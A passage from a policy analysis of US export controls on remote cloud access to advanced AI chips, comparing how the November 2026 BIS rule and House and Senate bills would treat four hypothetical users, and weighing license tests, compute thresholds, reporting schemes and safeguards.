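- A large Chinese firm rents 20,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center.
- A California start-up with a Chinese parent company rents 200 H100s in Oregon.
- A university in Singapore owns 1,000 H100s and gives accounts to collaborators in China.

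The table shows whether each user would trigger a license requirement for anyone, including the chip supplier. It assumes nobody knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The last two columns show what each bill would add to the November rule. An asterisk means the result depends on the Secretary of Commerce finding a serious risk and BIS then writing a license requirement. A dagger means the result depends on unsettled wording.

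| User | Before November 2026 | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Boston | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Chinese firm in Malaysia | No | Yes for new chips; existing rentals† | Yes* | Yes* |
| California start-up | No | No | Foreign staff only* | Only for access from abroad*† |
| Singapore university | No | Yes for new chips; existing collaborations† | Yes* | Chinese collaborators only*† |

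Only the House bill would cover the student while she is in Boston. The Senate bill might not cover her even if she logged in from Shanghai over the summer. It is limited to IaaS as the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it, where the customer controls the operating system. On a shared academic cluster, administrators usually control the operating system and users submit jobs.

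The Chinese firm's chips have a combined TPP of about 317 million, 26 times the November threshold. Any supplier who knows about the rental needs a license to deliver the chips. If the firm was already using them in November, BIS's demand that the data center get a license within 90 days has a weaker legal basis.

The start-up's 200 H100s total about 3.2 million TPP, so they would be below the threshold even in a foreign data center. The House bill would cover its engineers on work visas but not the company, while the Senate bill would cover the company only for access from abroad. If an American employee logged in during a trip to Vancouver, BIS would have to decide whether the employee or the company was using the chips.

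The Singapore university can keep its H100s, but suppliers need a license to send it more, even if it drops all its Chinese collaborators. Its collaborations could create a second problem because its 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold in BIS's rule on computing provided "to or for an entity" headquartered in China. That could include a collaborator's university, although an individual scientist has no headquarters. BIS would also have to decide whether to count all the chips that collaborators can use or only those they actually use. If it counts all the chips they can use, an account with access to the whole machine could put the university over the limit. The House bill would go much further, because even a Singaporean professor logging in from across campus would be a foreign person using an American-controlled item remotely.

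### Customers and amounts

The next table applies five possible tests to the same users, supposing that each test covered chips everywhere, including in the United States.

| Who needs a license | Student | Chinese firm | Start-up | Singapore university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign persons | Yes | Yes | Foreign staff | Yes |
| Entities with a Chinese headquarters or parent | No | Yes | Yes | For Chinese partner institutions |
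| Companies on the Entity List | No | If listed | If listed | If a partner is listed |
| Anyone using more than 757 H100s | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entities with a Chinese headquarters or parent using more than 757 H100s | No | Yes | No | If Chinese partners use more than 757 |

A ban on all foreign persons would spare providers from working out which foreigners are Chinese, but Tan warns that it would cost providers a lot of revenue and anger allied governments. A headquarters test is narrower, and companies already have some practice with it. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the test has been used for chip sales since November 2023.

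In May 2023, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown's CSET, advised against a country-wide control on cloud access, meant to stop anyone in China from renting chips that BIS does not let companies ship there. Because BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export, the paper argued that BIS would have to regulate the conduct of US persons instead, which would have covered American providers and any Americans working for foreign ones. A foreign provider could have escaped the control by taking Americans off its China sales team, and American companies would have borne most of the burden.

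CSET (2024) repeated this advice in a comment to BIS, noting that the Indian provider Yotta had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. The November rule largely avoids the problem because it regulates the supply of chips. Yotta's suppliers would need a license to deliver chips for a large Chinese customer, regardless of who was on Yotta's sales team. CSET also judged that few Chinese companies were seeking controlled chips from American providers, and found little public evidence that they trained frontier models on foreign clouds. Later estimates of at least 670,000 rented H100-equivalents worldwide have made the second point outdated. CSET's warning that a control would create a larger market for Chinese chips still applies.

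For data centers in the United States, BIS's main tool is still its power to control what US persons do. CSET thought BIS "arguably" had authority to use that power against rentals to any customer in China. The 2018 Act clearly supports such controls only for weapons work and for foreign military, security or intelligence services, so a ban on renting to ordinary commercial customers would be open to challenge.

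A still narrower test would cover only companies on the Entity List. Egan and Heim recommended this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), alongside identity checks on the largest customers, reasoning that the government could extend the restriction quickly if models became more dangerous. Providers can easily check a list, but it misses companies that BIS has not named. ByteDance was not on BIS's lists, so this design would have allowed its planned cluster in Malaysia, the largest rental that journalists have found.

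#### Measuring the amount

CSET called a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best way to find large AI models in development. Officials get more cases than they can review if the threshold is too low, and miss smaller models that are still dangerous if it is too high.

The choice of unit matters as much as the number. The November rule counts the capacity of the chips a customer can use, while President Biden's 2023 order set its line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported that line because it excluded existing models but would include the next generation. At 40% of their peak speed, as is typical in training, the Chinese firm's 20,000 H100s would need this long to reach the line:

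10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

The Singapore university would need eight years and the start-up 40. A line based on operations would let the Chinese firm train one model after another, as long as no run took five months, whereas a capacity limit would apply from the first day.

An amount test alone would require American AI companies and allied universities to get licenses, because they use far more than 757 H100s. Adding a customer test avoids this, but the combination would still miss Chinese firms that hide their ownership or stay under the limit at each of several providers.

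#### Applying both tests inside the United States

Congress could apply both tests to data centers in the United States by adding a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to the Senate bill, which currently has no minimum. The bill would then give BIS no power over smaller accounts, whatever the Secretary found.

That would still not cover a Chinese firm whose California subsidiary rents 20,000 H100s in Oregon and hires local staff to use them. The Senate bill applies only to access from abroad, so it treats this subsidiary the same as the start-up with 200. Once the subsidiary had trained a model, it could probably send the weights to Beijing without a license, because the control list no longer covers weights. Congress could cover the subsidiary by extending the bill to domestic access by Chinese-owned companies above the threshold. American employees of an American company would then need permission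 to use machines in their own country, which would be a large step for a law about exports. Controlling the export of weights would be more conventional, but it is much harder to stop files from leaving the country than chips.

### Purpose

A control based on purpose can cover a small military contractor that a threshold would miss. In the second part of CSET's 2023 work, researchers considered barring American providers from supplying any cloud computing, including on ordinary chips, to Chinese military, security and intelligence services. The researchers thought this more feasible than a country-wide ban.

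The student, the start-up and the Singapore university would need a license only if their work had such a purpose. The Chinese firm would not need one to train an ordinary commercial model, but Chinese forces could adopt that model later. CSET concedes that it is "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese entity is purely commercial, because Beijing encourages companies to share technology with the military. Governments also disagree about which organizations count as security services. In one of CSET's examples, a French company runs a data center in Indonesia, and the control would not apply if no Americans took part in the sale.

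The targets are also unlikely to be customers. CSET observes that Chinese law would usually stop military-affiliated companies from sending sensitive data to foreign clouds, and that these companies have their own reasons to avoid American surveillance. A purpose test would probably find few violations, but it would require providers to ask what all their customers were doing. It is a useful supplement for known military users, and the EAR already contain a narrow version for military intelligence and weapons work.

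### Type of service

Limiting a control to IaaS protects people who only use finished software, such as a chatbot. The House bill has no such limit. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could bring cases under the bill against both foreign and American companies.

Limiting the controls to IaaS would let the Chinese firm switch to a managed platform running on the same 20,000 H100s. The broader definition that IAPS recommends would prevent this, but it would also be more likely to cover shared academic clusters. Under the Senate bill's other limits, the student in Boston would still be exempt, but the Singapore university's collaborators in China probably would not. Congress would have more reason to add a threshold if it adopted the broader definition.

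The type of cloud service is a poor guide to risk because it depends on who installs the software. It is a reasonable basis for excluding SaaS, but it does not distinguish a frontier developer from a student who rents one chip.

### Reporting without licenses

The lightest option is to let everyone rent computing but require providers to report their sales. Heim and Egan suggested that American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese accounts might show that a developer was splitting its work to avoid a threshold.

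They also wanted providers to share information about customers just below the threshold. To protect other customers' privacy, they proposed private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. The method could expose a firm that rents 700 H100s from each of two providers, but only if the firm gives both the same name.

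A reporting rule would not require any of the four users to get a license, so research would continue. It would also show officials how much computing Chinese firms use, which CSET thought would help the government measure China's progress in AI. But the Chinese firm could keep training too, and the rule wouldn't cover the firm's Malaysian data center unless BIS made reporting a condition of receiving chips. Reporting is a weak substitute for a control on large Chinese customers, but it would be a good first step for data centers in the United States, where the government knows very little about who rents computing and how much they rent.

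### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Congress could exempt remote computing for fundamental research, as the EAR already exempt research results that scientists intend to publish. This would protect the student and much of the Singapore university's work. However, a large commercial laboratory in China could claim the same exemption, because Chinese developers publish too. DeepSeek, for example, described V3 in a technical report and released its weights. Congress could instead exempt students and staff of American universities while they are in the United States. That exemption would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't cover the Singapore university or the foreign engineers in American companies.

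**Licenses for trusted institutions.** BIS could approve a university once and let it manage its own users. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) is a precedent. It lets foreign data centers apply for advance approval, subject to a rigorous review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let trusted American and allied companies build data centers in many countries under a single authorization, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But BIS can vet a university without learning anything about the thousands of people who have accounts there. It would be tempted to set conditions on who may log in, and universities could end up screening students by nationality after all.

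**Small-quantity exceptions.** The AI Diffusion Rule also had an exception for purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. If BIS revived it for the five countries that the November rule added, the Singapore university could buy another 1,000 H100s without a license. Smugglers could also use it by placing orders through many small companies. BIS considers those countries risky because of this kind of smuggling, so it might limit the exception to universities and hospitals that it can easily identify.

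The 2018 Act recommends that BIS decide license applications within 30 days. Congress could make that deadline binding and treat a missed deadline as approval. With its small staff, BIS might respond by refusing difficult applications on the last day, or it might let a dangerous one through. A mistaken approval would be hard to reverse, because a firm with 20,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's reported training run for V3 in about six days and keep the model after BIS canceled the license. Automatic approval is much safer for small accounts like the student's, where a delay does the most harm relative to the risk.

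**Sunset dates.** Under the Senate bill, the authority "to impose controls on remote access" would end after ten years, and Congress would have to decide whether the controls had worked. The wording leaves some doubt about whether controls already in force would end too. The date is also set without regard to the danger, so the power could lapse when it was most needed. Even after a lapse, controls might continue, since presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls in force for years after the 1979 law expired. A shorter expiry date on each threshold might be more useful. BIS would keep its underlying authority but would have to reconsider each threshold every two years or so, as chips improve and developers need less computing to train the same model.
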